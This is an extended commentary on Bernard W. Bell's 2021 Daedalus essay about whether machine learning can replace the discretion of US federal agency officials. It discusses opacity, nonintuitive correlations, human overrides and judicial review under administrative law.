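# Bernard W. Bell's "Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?"

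## The essay, its question and the image of the sorcerer

Bernard W. Bell's *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) is a fifteen-page essay on whether machine learning can take over decisions that officials of US federal agencies now make. These agencies, such as the Social Security Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, carry out the laws Congress passes. They have used computers to store records for decades, and few people object when a program sorts the mail or times traffic lights. Bell, a law professor, asks about the decisions by which government coerces people, such as fining a firm, refusing a benefit or taking away a licence. The people affected can't ignore these decisions as they could a program's suggestion about what to buy.

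Bell thinks machine learning could in theory resolve two old complaints about agencies. The first is that low-level officials decide similar cases differently and stray from their agency's policy, and the second is that the agency's written rules are often too crude for the cases they cover. But even a program's makers may be unable to explain fully how it reached a result, and the statistical links it relies on may make no sense to anyone. Both features conflict with administrative law, which governs how agencies may act. Bell concludes that this conflict will hold back agencies' most ambitious uses of the technology, "at least for now". That qualification makes his conclusion partly a forecast about engineering as well as a claim about law.

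Bell came to the subject as a lawyer. According to Rutgers Law School's profile *Bernard Bell*, he clerked for Supreme Court Justice Byron White, litigated civil cases for the federal government in New York, and joined Rutgers in 1994. He has sat on the governing council of the American Bar Association's administrative law section and consulted for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. Most of the essay's examples of agencies using AI come from a 2020 study for the Conference.

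The essay appeared in the Summer 2021 issue (volume 150, number 3) of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which publishes by invitation only. The issue, titled "The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century: Deconstruction and/or Reconstruction", was about the administrative state (government through agencies) rather than AI. In *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century*, the guest editor, Mark Tushnet (2021), started from a remark about "deconstructing" that state by Stephen Bannon, an adviser to President Trump. Most of the other contributors wrote about Congress, the courts, cost-benefit analysis or the response to the pandemic. This focus probably explains why Bell spends more pages on how agencies work than on how algorithms do.

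### What agencies do

Bell sorts the coercive work of agencies into enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking, which roughly match the work of prosecutors, courts and legislatures.

Enforcement means watching the people and firms an agency regulates, spotting violations and seeking penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, does this when it looks for insider trading. One of its machine learning tools flags events that may deserve an investigation, and an official decides whether to go further. No agency can pursue every violation, so the law gives agencies wide freedom to choose their targets. The law also generally doesn't treat the burden of being investigated as a harm, even though a firm may spend a year producing documents. Bell therefore suggests that choosing whom to investigate need not count as a consequential decision. On this view, there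 are few legal obstacles to using an algorithm that only picks targets.

Adjudication is an agency's decision on one person's or firm's rights, benefits, licence or liability, such as the Social Security Administration's decision on whether an applicant is too disabled to work. Bell points out that agencies with huge caseloads adjudicate differently from courts, and compares them to car insurers. A court trying an accident case asks whether each driver behaved reasonably, which is partly a moral question, while an insurer with thousands of claims looks at who broke the traffic laws. The disability programme took a similar shortcut long before machine learning. Its officials follow five fixed steps, and at the last one they use a printed grid to get a yes or a no from the applicant's age, education and capacity for physical effort.

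Rulemaking produces general commands that resemble statutes. Agencies often make these rules by notice and comment, a procedure in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's responses, sometimes thousands of them. The Environmental Protection Agency made such rules when it set greenhouse gas standards for cars, using a computer model called OMEGA to predict how carmakers would comply. OMEGA does not use machine learning, but Bell treats it as a forerunner of programs that would. Bell expects less from machine learning in rulemaking because, as the law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue, whoever writes a rule has to make value judgments and needs a view of what the rule would cause.

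### Octane ratings and the force of law

Bell uses the example of octane ratings at gas stations to explain the difference between agency rules that bind the public and those that do not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the power to stop unfair and deceptive trade practices. Suppose consumer research persuades it that a gas station deceives drivers if it fails to post octane ratings. The FTC could say so in a guidance rule, which steers officials or informs the public but lacks the force of law. It would then have to prove that the missing rating was deceptive each time it took a station to court. If it instead issued a legislative rule, which has the force of law, it would only have to prove that the rating was missing, and the station's owner could no longer argue that customers knew what they were buying.

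Bell presents this as a hypothetical, but such a rule existed. The Federal Register (1971), the US government's official gazette, listed it on January 12, 1971. Two trade associations and 34 refining companies sued, and a district court agreed that Congress had never given the FTC power to make binding rules of this sort. The court of appeals reversed. In *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC*, Judge J. Skelly Wright (1973) made almost exactly Bell's point. He wrote that the FTC would still have to bring a complaint, hold a hearing and issue an order against each offender, but that the rule would "narrow the inquiry" in that hearing.

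The FTC's power to make such rules is less secure now than when Bell wrote. In 2024 a federal court in Texas held that the FTC lacked authority to issue a rule against most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor, and in September 2025 the agency voted to drop its appeal. In *General Rulemaking Grants and the Federal Trade Commission*, Katz, George and colleagues (2025) defend the 1973 decision and warn that the reasoning against it could unsettle thousands of rules at other agencies. The dispute does not threaten octane labels, because they rest on a later rule, first published in 1979, which the FTC (2022) traces to a separate statute on the marketing of petroleum.

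Guidance also has more practical force than its legal status suggests. Tushnet notes that a firm facing an expensive defence has strong reasons to follow it, whether or not it binds. The distinction between the two sorts of rule is therefore much less clear in practice than in court.

Bell needs the distinction because a legislative rule already resembles an algorithm. The lawmaker picks a trait that tends to accompany some harm and attaches a legal consequence to the trait. People accept that the fit is never perfect. Bell doubts that they would accept a rule whose trait had no intelligible relation to the harm, even if the trait predicted the harm fairly well, and is unsure whether such a rule would be acceptable even as guidance for deciding individual cases.

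### What machine learning does well and badly

Programmers of older government software had to write every rule and make sure the rules fitted both the world and the agency's aims. Bell uses "AI/ML algorithm" to mean a program that finds patterns in data by machine learning. Such a program depends much less on programmers, though people still choose the data.

In supervised learning, the training data include the outcomes, and the program builds a model to predict them. For example, a system could study past disability claims, each marked as granted or refused, and then estimate the chance that a new claim will be granted. In unsupervised learning, the data have no such labels, and the program looks for structure in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses an unsupervised model on brokers' trading records to find anomalies that may point to insider trading.

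Bell says machine learning is good at finding clusters in a population, finding outliers, deriving rules of association (people with this trait tend to have that one), and predicting, either by putting a case into a category or by estimating a number. He considers it "currently less useful" for estimating the effects of an intervention, and says it cannot settle moral questions. It is also "presumably" a poor way to choose between witnesses who remember the same event differently, as when a labour case depends on a conversation of which a manager and an employee give conflicting accounts.

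Bell relies on a 2020 article by the law scholar Aziz Huq for the points about causes and morals. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) still ranks that article as the leading treatment of whether people have a right to a human decision, but adds that the technology has changed dramatically since. The point about witnesses is Bell's own, made because Bell thought it was unclear what the data inputs would be in such a dispute. That was a fair objection to a program that worked on columns of figures, but a language model can take the transcript as its input. The difficulty now is whether anyone should trust the model's assessment of who is telling the truth.

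### Breakfast fruit and shoes

Bell shows how strange a useful correlation can be by imagining a program that predicts people's taste in shoes from the fruit they buy for breakfast. The prediction may be good even though nobody thinks the fruit influences the taste in shoes. Bell takes the example from *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* by Selbst and Barocas (2018), who took it from a 2012 article by the law scholar Paul Ohm.

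Bell uses "black box" for two properties, opacity and nonintuitive correlation. Opacity means that even an algorithm's makers cannot fully explain how it reached a result. A nonintuitive correlation predicts well, although no one can see why the two correlated things should go together. Selbst and Barocas insist on separating these properties. They call the first inscrutability and use "opacity" for details that someone keeps secret. In their account, a model becomes inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that a person cannot work out in their head what it will do with a given input. More variables make this harder, as do outputs that jump suddenly or that rise and then fall as an input steadily grows.

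The fruit rule could be as short and clear as "Grapefruit buyers prefer brogues," and we would still not know why it is true. Selbst and Barocas also describe a real credit-scoring system, reported in 1980, that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 for the two years after that. An applicant could not get back to 39 until seven and a half years had passed. They cite the system for its complexity, but this one scale is easy to read. It is much harder to explain why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has stayed for three years.

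In the reverse case, a model might predict which restaurants will fail a hygiene inspection using only past violations, customers' complaints and the age of the kitchen, but combine them through thousands of interacting rules. Each factor is plainly relevant, yet no inspector could follow the rules. Selbst and Barocas would add that nobody can call such a model intuitive as a whole, since nobody can check whether it combines the factors sensibly.

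The two problems need different remedies. A usable description of the rules helps when nobody can read the model, but when the rules are readable and still baffling, people need a reason why they are as they are. Making every model readable would therefore meet only part of Bell's objection. Selbst and Barocas also question a step that Bell takes quickly, from "nonintuitive" to "correlation is not causation". Causes can be as surprising as mere correlations, particularly in human behaviour, so proving a cause would not always give people the satisfying story they want.

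### Magic and reasons

The word "sorcerers" occurs only in the title, and Bell never explains it, but he does use the related word "magic" in the body of the essay. He calls machine learning "a sort of empirical magic", writes of an agency revealing its algorithms' magic, and ends by saying that agencies will have to make the "black box" magic more transparent and intuitive. Together, these phrases suggest a fairly plain meaning for the image. Machine learning is "empirical" because it draws on data and often works, and "magic" because no one can see why it works.

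Bell's automated sorcerer might do precisely what the agency wanted, yet the agency would still be unable to tell the person affected why. This worry differs from the one in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Bell does not use. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the story to warn about machines that carry out orders too literally, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem that will not stop cleaning.

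Bell judges the technology by whether it could bring agencies closer to what the German sociologist Max Weber described as administration according to "purely objective considerations". The sentence Bell borrows is about human bureaucracy. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber chiefly used "objective" to mean that officials handle business by calculable rules and "without regard for persons", and a well-built algorithm might do that better than any office of clerks. But Weber also held that a system of "rationally debatable" reasons stands behind every bureaucratic act, in which the official either applies a norm or weighs ends and means. Even the caricature of a judge that Weber mentions, an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top, delivers its reasons along with the verdict. Bell does not quote this passage on reasons, though it fits the essay's argument better than the line Bell chose.

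Bell names three norms of administrative law that the technology puts at risk. Agencies should judge people individually and by criteria announced in advance, but a program can show only that people with a certain combination of traits generally warrant a certain treatment. A regulation should be a rational means to some end, and one based on the fruit correlation would fail that test, however well the correlation predicted. Finally, agencies' decisions should be transparent to the public and open to review by outsiders such as courts, but outsiders can hardly review a result that the agency cannot explain.

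## How algorithms could replace officials' discretion

An agency might accept these risks because machine learning could ease a problem that every large bureaucracy has. Line officials, the lower-level employees who decide individual cases, must follow agency policy and treat like cases alike. Bell considers getting them to do so the critical internal challenge for government agencies. Reviewing their decisions helps, but reviewers repeat much of the work, and someone must keep the reviewers consistent too. Training costs money, and some officials resist. Bell repeats President Truman's reported remark that General Eisenhower, as president, would give orders and nothing would happen.

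### Rules and the pilot aged sixty

Written rules are the usual remedy. Bell defines a rule as a test whose result varies little with the circumstances. Officials can easily follow a rule, and supervisors can quickly spot departures from it. But any rule covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and simpler rules do so more often.

In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airlines from using pilots aged sixty or older, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many pilots over sixty have a much lower risk than many pilots under sixty, so the rule grounded safe pilots and left riskier ones flying. Bell thinks that decisions based on each pilot's medical records would have been more accurate. Even a rule that combined age with several health factors would have grounded fewer healthy pilots.

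An agency can make its rules more flexible by giving officials discretion, which lets them respond to factors that the drafters did not foresee or that nobody can quantify. But two officials with the same discretion will use it differently, so the agency's decisions become inconsistent again.

Bell then considers a rule that could take "virtually innumerable factors into account". A program could apply such a rule, though no official could do so by hand. The rule would decide fewer cases wrongly, so officials would need less discretion to correct errors, and applicants with the same data would get the same answer. This argument, only a few sentences long, is the core of Bell's positive case for machine learning.

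Bell admits in a note that the argument assumes circumstances do not fundamentally change. He replies that an algorithm can adjust to new data, while agencies' formal rules are notoriously slow to change. The reply is reasonable, but it deals with only one of the two reasons for discretion. Using more factors helps when the drafters overlooked something that is recorded in the data, but considerations that nobody can quantify never reach the program.

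### The disability grid

Social Security's disability programme shows how far an agency can go with rules alone. The agency decides who is too disabled to work by following its five fixed steps, rather than by treating the decision as an open moral question about which members of society are the "deserving poor". In the first four steps, officials check whether the applicant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches one on the agency's list of disabling conditions, and whether the applicant can still do their old job. If these steps don't settle the claim, officials decide in the fifth whether the national economy has enough other jobs that the applicant could do. This requires a prediction, which officials take from the printed grid. The grid dates from 1978, and officials were still using it when Bell wrote.

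Even so, judges disagree enormously. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, compared the 2018 decisions of the agency's administrative law judges, who hold hearings on disputed claims. In one region, one judge granted 8% of cases and another granted 98%. Offices assign cases to their judges at random, and chance could not explain the spread. A likely reason is that judges still have to decide how much an applicant can lift, and for how long, before they can use the grid.

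These figures strengthen the case for an algorithm, but they also make it hard to say what the algorithm should aim at. Doctors can record heart attacks, so the aviation agency could check a program's predictions about pilots. Engstrom and Ho, quoting the law scholar Jerry Mashaw, note that disability decisions have "no objective, external referent" for accuracy. A program trained on past awards would learn from the judges who disagree so widely, so it could make decisions more uniform without making them more correct. Bell's expectation that finer measures will reduce wrong decisions is therefore more convincing for pilots than for disability claims.

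### The tools of 2020

Most of Bell's examples come from *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 study by Engstrom, Ho and two other law scholars. Their team looked for machine learning at about 140 federal departments and agencies. Bell concludes from their findings that agencies mostly used algorithms to assist officials, who still made the decisions.

The tools that Bell describes at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are part of ARTEMIS, a system that looks for people who repeatedly trade on inside information. It starts with the reports that companies must file when something important happens to them. One program sorts these reports by type of event, such as a merger or the dismissal of a chief executive, and another then picks out events for an official to review. If the official asks brokers for records of who bought and sold, the unsupervised model compares them with records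 from earlier requests, and staff consider any anomalies. Engstrom and Ho see a weakness in the model's data, which cover only the trading that staff chose to ask about, so the results partly reflect the staff's earlier hunches.

One of Social Security's three tools grouped similar claims, using facts such as the applicant's age, impairments and home state. Bell describes this as an attempt to send similar cases to the same judge. According to Engstrom and Ho, however, concerns about labour relations kept the agency from moving cases between adjudicators, and the groups changed only the order in which each adjudicator took their own cases. The agency reported that productivity rose 7% and errors fell 12.5% in an early pilot.

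Another tool estimated each claim's chance of success. In Bell's account, officials used the estimates to move claims likely to succeed to the front of the queue, and a judge still decided each claim. Engstrom and Ho add that the agency wanted to save the cost of hearings, and that a person would review the claims the model picked out and could recommend granting them.

The most ambitious tool, Insight, checks a draft decision for mistakes, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist or a misuse of the grid. The adjudicator decides whether to change the draft. Insight also shows managers which errors are common and which judges are outliers, so it is a tool for supervision as well as proofreading. Employees who used it found more errors and finished cases faster. But they had chosen to use it, and Engstrom and Ho warn that they may have been more motivated than their colleagues.

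None of these tools decided a case by itself in 2020, though each could affect which case an official opened next or what the official noticed in it.

### Binding or nonbinding

An agency that wants more uniformity than this has to decide whether an algorithm's results will bind its officials. If the results are binding, Bell expects the agency to need far fewer line officials, and those who remain to lose status. But people still have to choose the training data and adjust the algorithm as it goes out of date, and each of these choices can affect thousands of cases at once. Data specialists do this work, and leaders without technical training may find them even harder to manage than the line officials they replaced.

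Bell adds that the algorithm is so opaque that not even the head of the agency could say precisely what policy it applies. If the head wanted a stricter policy on back pain, a memo to the judges might once have been enough. With the algorithm, the head would have to ask a specialist to change the model and then rely on the specialist to confirm that the change had worked. The worry is older than machine learning in government. Bell cites a 2002 article in which Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how earlier information technology was turning "street-level" bureaucracies into "system-level" ones.

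If the algorithm's results are only advice, the agency has to say when officials may override them. Bell draws on Aziz Huq's work to argue that overrides may produce no better results than the algorithm alone. They may also bring back the intuitive, uneven judgment that the agency was trying to remove. Engstrom and Ho describe how this could happen at Social Security, where some judges will check a program's work more carefully than others. The present gap in judges' award rates could then become a gap in their willingness to depart from the program's recommendation.

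Officials also need to know how the algorithm reached its recommendation. Suppose it recommends refusing a disability claim, but the official thinks the applicant's chronic pain justifies approving it. Overriding the recommendation corrects an omission if the algorithm gave pain no weight, but counts the pain twice if the algorithm already weighted it heavily. An official who cannot see the weights cannot tell which of these the override would do.

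An SEC program reads investment advisers' disclosure forms and labels some advisers "high risk". The label alone, drawn from dozens of pages, often didn't persuade SEC staff, who wanted to know which section had triggered it and why. Bell cites this as a sign that staff may resist opaque tools. Engstrom and Ho are hopeful because staff were free to ignore the SEC's tools, which put pressure on the technologists to win them over by making the models easier to explain. The SEC could remove that pressure by making the tools compulsory.

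### Whether overrides help

Evidence gathered around the time of Bell's essay supports the doubts about overrides but is discouraging about explanations. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often follow a program's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake, frequently detaining defendants whom a risk score had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

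Explanations did not reliably help. In some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in another, seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its errors. These findings don't contradict Bell, who argues only that officials cannot override recommendations sensibly without an explanation. But an agency that provides one should not assume that its officials will override recommendations well.

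Officials do sometimes override algorithms well. Green mentions a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A judge who departs from a risk score may also be right, because these scores leave out things that judges have to consider. The different treatment of defendants with the same score is harder to excuse. This research predates the spread of chatbots in government offices, so it doesn't show whether officials make better overrides when they can question a program in ordinary language.

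If an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects officials to override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, Green thinks, an agency should have to publish evidence that its officials can oversee it effectively, and then win public approval. Otherwise, Green argues, human oversight lets agency leaders pass the blame for a bad system to frontline staff who have little power over it. Bell does not discuss this drawback of the nonbinding option.

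### Where the discretion goes

More recent work suggests that an algorithm can move discretion away from line officials even when it only advises them. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion among the levels of a bureaucracy. Their paper is conceptual and relies on other people's case studies. In several of these, line officials kept real choices. Civil servants in Valencia, Spain, could disregard a program's alerts about irregular public purchases, and Danish caseworkers could reject a program's suggestions about jobseekers. In two Swedish municipalities, software handled the routine parts of welfare applications, and caseworkers made the final decision when a case called for judgment. The Swedish example is weaker evidence about machine learning because much of that software automated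 fixed routines.

Other cases went less well. Judges in Pennsylvania often ignored a score that predicted reoffending because they did not understand how it worked, much as Bell would have expected. In Switzerland, caseworkers kept their discretion, but scores for jobseekers' employability nudged them towards clients who were easy to place.

Goldsmith and Yang also think that supervisors may gain power. Managers can use AI to compare officials' decisions with the agency's rules and spot departures quickly. In Brazil's environmental police, commanders already use digital dashboards to follow what officers do in the field. Bell worries instead that leaders will lose control of policy. Both could happen, depending on the tool. Supervisors gain power from software that records what line officials do, as Insight does. If the software makes the decision itself, using weights that nobody can interpret,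 power is more likely to go to the people who maintain it.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in the AI register that Canada's federal government published in November 2025. About 86% of the systems were for the government's own employees, and trained staff kept the authority to decide. But the systems often influenced which cases those staff examined, and in what order. Risk-scoring tools also converted experienced officers' case-by-case judgments into fixed criteria and thresholds. One border agency program uses 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags, but its register entry contains almost nothing about how officers use them. Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions rather than daily work, so they cannot show whether officers treat such flags as suggestions or orders.

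Their findings make Bell's distinction between binding and nonbinding algorithms less clear. An officer can override a flag, but if officers review only flagged cases, the program's result is in effect final for all the others.

The specialists who set the thresholds may not work for the government. The 2020 American study found that agencies had built most of their algorithms themselves, but in the Canadian register, departments had built 43% of the systems and outside vendors had supplied 38%. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems. An agency head who struggles to manage data specialists on staff will probably find it harder to manage a supplier's specialists, whom the agency controls mainly through a contract.

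## Individual judgment, reasons and judicial review

### Prediction and past facts

Opacity is a bigger problem when a decision reaches a court, because the agency then has to justify the result to outsiders. How serious it is depends partly on the question the agency had to answer. Machine learning suits decisions that depend on predictions, such as the last step of the disability test or the grant of a professional licence. It is less suited to deciding whether an employer punished a worker for union activity, which depends on what particular people said and did.

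In a footnote, Bell imagines that A's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Anyone guessing its colour tomorrow should say blue. But if the question is whether the screen was blue at 9:33 last night, when B could see it, it would be odd to rely on the 90% figure without asking B, because the figure can't show which evenings were exceptions.

The figure still has some value as evidence. If B says the screen was not blue, and B is right about such things 95% of the time, the chance that it was blue falls from 90% to about 32%. A correlation can therefore contribute to a finding about the past, but Bell's example is a good argument against letting it replace evidence about the case itself.

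Bell compares this with lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A study may show that a chemical causes a disease and estimate the risk to a population, but the court must decide whether the chemical caused this plaintiff's disease. If exposure doubles the rate of an illness, then on simple assumptions half of the exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, and the court can't tell from the study which half.

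### Allentown Mack and the unannounced standard

Bell's main precedent is a labour case, *Allentown Mack Sales and Service, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*. Justice Antonin Scalia (1998) explained in it that an employer who believed a union had lost its majority could ask the Board for an election, refuse to bargain, or poll the workers. The Board treated refusing to bargain and polling as unfair labour practices unless the employer had a "good faith reasonable doubt" about the union's support.

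The dispute before the Supreme Court involved a Pennsylvania truck dealership whose new owner hired 32 of the 45 existing workers. Some workers had told the owner that the union had lost support. The company refused to recognise the union and polled its workers. The Board found that the company had lacked a reasonable doubt about the union's support. The Supreme Court accepted the Board's test as rational but held that the evidence did not support this finding.

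Bell relies on the Court's reasoning that an agency violates basic principles of adjudication when it announces one standard and applies another, even if it does so consistently. The Board had announced that employers needed only a reasonable doubt about the union's majority, but in practice it made them prove that the union had lost it. Bell thinks an algorithm does the same, because it creates its own standard and applies it "sub rosa", or in secret.

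This argument is convincing for a program that learns from an agency's past decisions. A model trained on the Board's rulings would have learned the stricter test that the Board applied. But a model trained on later outcomes, such as whether applicants found work, is meant to estimate what the announced standard names. Even if its estimates are poor, that does not mean the agency is applying a secret standard.

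An agency could also try to cure the defect by announcing the model as the standard, so that the announced and applied standards match. For example, its regulation might state that applicants qualify if a named model scores them above 70. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) consider a similar rule, which would state only that an algorithm will run continuously and set the requirements. They think the agency probably wouldn't need a new rulemaking for every update, but the rule might still not provide enough reasons and transparency. Bell expects judges to be uneasy about updates that bypass notice and comment.

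Announcing the model would therefore solve only part of the problem. Applicants would know which program decides their claims, but not what criteria it applies. The agency would still have to show that the model is a rational way to carry out the statute.

### The truck-driver rule

Bell tests that requirement with a hypothetical rule for long-haul truck drivers. An algorithm finds that accidents correlate with a driver's credit score, certain genomic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency puts the correlation into a printed grid and uses it to grant or withdraw licences. Anyone can read the grid, so the remaining problem is that the correlation is nonintuitive.

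In an invented example, the grid flags 500 of 10,000 drivers. Of those 500, 100 crash, as do 380 of the other 9,500. The crash rate is 20% among flagged drivers and 4% among the rest, so flagged drivers are five times as likely to crash. Yet 400 of the 500 drivers whom the rule excludes would not have crashed, and the drivers who keep their licences account for 380 of the 480 crashes.

Bell objects that correlation is not causation, and that some more relevant factor may lie behind all three traits. Bell predicts that courts will demand either an intuitive link to dangerous driving or proof of a causal link, and will strike the rule down as arbitrary and capricious if it has neither.

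The rule could still reduce crashes without such proof, because it removes drivers rather than changing their credit scores. If the agency replaced the 500 flagged drivers with people as safe as the other 9,500, about 20 of the replacements would crash instead of 100. Knowing the cause would mainly make the agency more confident that the pattern will last.

Bell expects drivers to respond to a rule based on credit scores by working on their scores instead of their driving. As more of them do so, the score will probably become a worse guide to who drives dangerously.

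Bell also thinks government should base rewards and punishments on conduct, not on accidents of birth. But the rule against pilots aged sixty used a trait too, and everyone can see why age might matter to a pilot's health. Bell's objection is therefore more persuasive against traits with no visible bearing on the job than against traits in general. Race and gender are a separate matter, since an agency needs a strong justification for using them and can't simply assume that a person shares their group's characteristics.

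Notice and comment would also suffer, because an opponent such as a drivers' association could hardly rebut the correlation in a comment letter. If the agency can defend the correlation by showing that its method is sound, opponents must either find the real cause or prove that the link is a coincidence, which in effect means disproving every possible reason for it.

### Bell's dispute with Coglianese and Lehr

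Two of Bell's endnotes reject claims by Coglianese and Lehr. One is their claim that an algorithm's objective function, the mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, is enough to show a rational relationship between the algorithm and the government's goal. Bell says the truck-driver agency would have to supply an intuitive or causal link to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review.

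But Coglianese and Lehr made that claim about equal protection, the constitutional limit on discrimination by government. The usual test is so weak, they explain in *Transparency & Algorithmic Governance* (2019), that the government need not give any reason as long as a court could think of one. Bell says elsewhere in the essay that courts demand more of agency regulations than of legislation, so he and they could both be right about the tests they had in mind.

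On arbitrary-and-capricious review, Coglianese and Lehr rely on courts' deference to technical judgments. They would have an agency disclose its objective function, optimisation method and variables, and they expect judges to accept that explanation. They cite *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld the regulator's assumption that long-term storage of nuclear waste would have no environmental impact, and told courts to be "most deferential" to predictions at the frontiers of science. They also cite the law scholar Adrian Vermeule, who counted 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court had applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The agency won more than 90% of them.

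That record shows how little judges usually require of agencies, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat the truck-driver rule. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, so they are not a representative sample. And a court that defers to an agency's disputed reasons might not defer if the agency had no reason beyond the correlation.

Coglianese and Lehr also concede that machine learning could make only the simplest rules by itself, because it does not show what effects a rule would have. For other rules, they suggest adding simulations of how companies would respond to each possible regulation. This brings them closer to Bell than they appear in the endnotes.

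Bell disagrees more sharply with Coglianese and Lehr about protected characteristics. The law scholar Sonja Starr has criticised sentencing checklists, which give gender the same weight for everyone. Coglianese and Lehr reply that in a machine learning model, the effect of gender would vary with a person's age, education and many other facts, so it would be harder to call the generalisation "overbroad". Bell is "far more skeptical", and thinks life expectancy tables that used race would be unconstitutional however many other variables an algorithm added.

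Bell has the better argument here. Even in a very complex model, changing only the entry for race could change the result for some people. Those people could fairly complain that the government had treated them differently because of race.

### Coglianese's thermometer

Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), in the same issue of *Daedalus*, gives a fuller defence of automation. Coglianese argues that agencies could justify algorithms in much the same way as they justify relying on a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Agencies would describe the type of algorithm and its goal, and show that it met that goal at least as well as the existing process. They could test this, for example, by running the algorithm on randomly selected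 cases that officials also decide, and having experts examine the disagreements.

Coglianese thinks automation could even serve administrative law's aims better than officials do, because an algorithm needs a precisely stated goal and has no private interests to pursue at the public's expense. But it might lack empathy. Coglianese would rather have courts develop a right to human empathy than a right to a human decision, because the latter might preserve human errors along with human contact.

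The comparison with a thermometer works better for some decisions than for others. A thermometer measures temperature, which is what the food rule specifies, and a second thermometer can check the reading. Nobody can check one driver's risk score this way, because the grid may be right to give a driver a 20% chance of crashing even if the driver never crashes. Tests on thousands of drivers would give the agency good reason to trust its scores, but they would not explain why a particular driver lost their licence.

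### The Harvard Note and the drug rule

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned Note in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines a hypothetical rule much like Bell's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of harm from approved drugs, then runs it on imaginary ones. The model predicts serious harm to children from oral drugs that have a certain chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. The FDA doesn't know why this combination would be dangerous, and its historical data do not confirm the finding. But the model did well in earlier tests, so the agency requires extra testing and disclosure for any drug with all three features.

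Bell expects a counterintuitive rule like this to fail in court, but the Note argues that it would probably survive, at least formally. The FDA could provide "second-order" evidence, which supports the method behind a conclusion rather than the conclusion itself. If the agency designed, trained and tested its model sensibly, it is hard to call the agency arbitrary for acting on the results. The drug rule is also easier to defend than the truck-driver rule, because it requires more tests instead of taking away someone's job, and because a drug's ingredients are plainly relevant to its safety.

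The Note raises the concern that this review would fail to serve the law's aims of transparency, accountability and rationality. A sensibly designed system can still produce bad results. Amazon spent four years developing a program to select job applicants, but the program learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers tried to correct the bias but abandoned the project because they couldn't rule out other discrimination. A program's mistake about the risks of unapproved drugs would be much harder to notice.

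Congress may also tell an agency which factors to consider. The FDA could feed data on all of them into its model without knowing whether the model used them. The model might rely almost entirely on two factors and ignore a third, or infer a forbidden factor from the others.

Judges would find this difficult to police. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a court reviewed a conventional model of a beluga whale population by discussing understandable assumptions, such as how many belugas were killed by killer whales. A court reviewing the FDA's model might instead have to decide whether engineers chose a suitable optimisation algorithm. According to the Note, *Baltimore Gas* may not always apply either, because that decision deferred to an agency working within its own expertise, and the FDA's expertise is in drugs rather than computer science.

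The rule has a further weakness that the Note doesn't discuss. It depends on predictions about imaginary drugs, but the earlier tests presumably used real ones, so good results on those tests are only limited evidence that the predictions are accurate.

The Note proposes catching later errors through annual reports on a model's error rates and strange results, with a right to challenge its continued use. This would help most when the model keeps making decisions, as in another of the Note's examples, a Social Security model that approves the strongest claims and delays the weakest. If it began to delay only claimants named Daniel, the reports would expose the pattern. The proposal would help less with the drug rule, whose text stays the same once the model has suggested it.

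Bell's agency could follow the approach in the Note's easiest case. There, a Securities and Exchange Commission model flags many companies that engage in short-term lending of securities, and officials confirm the risk from enforcement records and their own knowledge. They can then defend a disclosure rule without relying on the model. If research found that the truck drivers' three traits were all associated with poor sleep, Bell's agency could write a rule about sleep.

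### Reasons as respect

Even if a court accepted evidence about a model's design, the person affected might still have grounds for complaint. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people reasons is part of treating them as rational beings. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit. When the applicant asks why, the official says only who made the appointment, when and under which laws, and that care was taken to avoid bias. The applicant still doesn't know why the claim failed. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an account of how engineers built an algorithm also fails to explain its decision to the person affected.

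Some scholars reply that human minds are black boxes too, since nobody can trace a decision through an official's brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that the law requires the considerations that the official thought justified the decision, and has never required such a trace. Officials may lie or misunderstand their own motives, but lawyers can question their answers because lawyers and officials reason in similar ways.

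Language models make this contrast less clear, because they can write a plausible justification for almost any decision. By Sarid and Ben-Zvi's standard, such a justification would help only if it gave the considerations that actually produced the decision.

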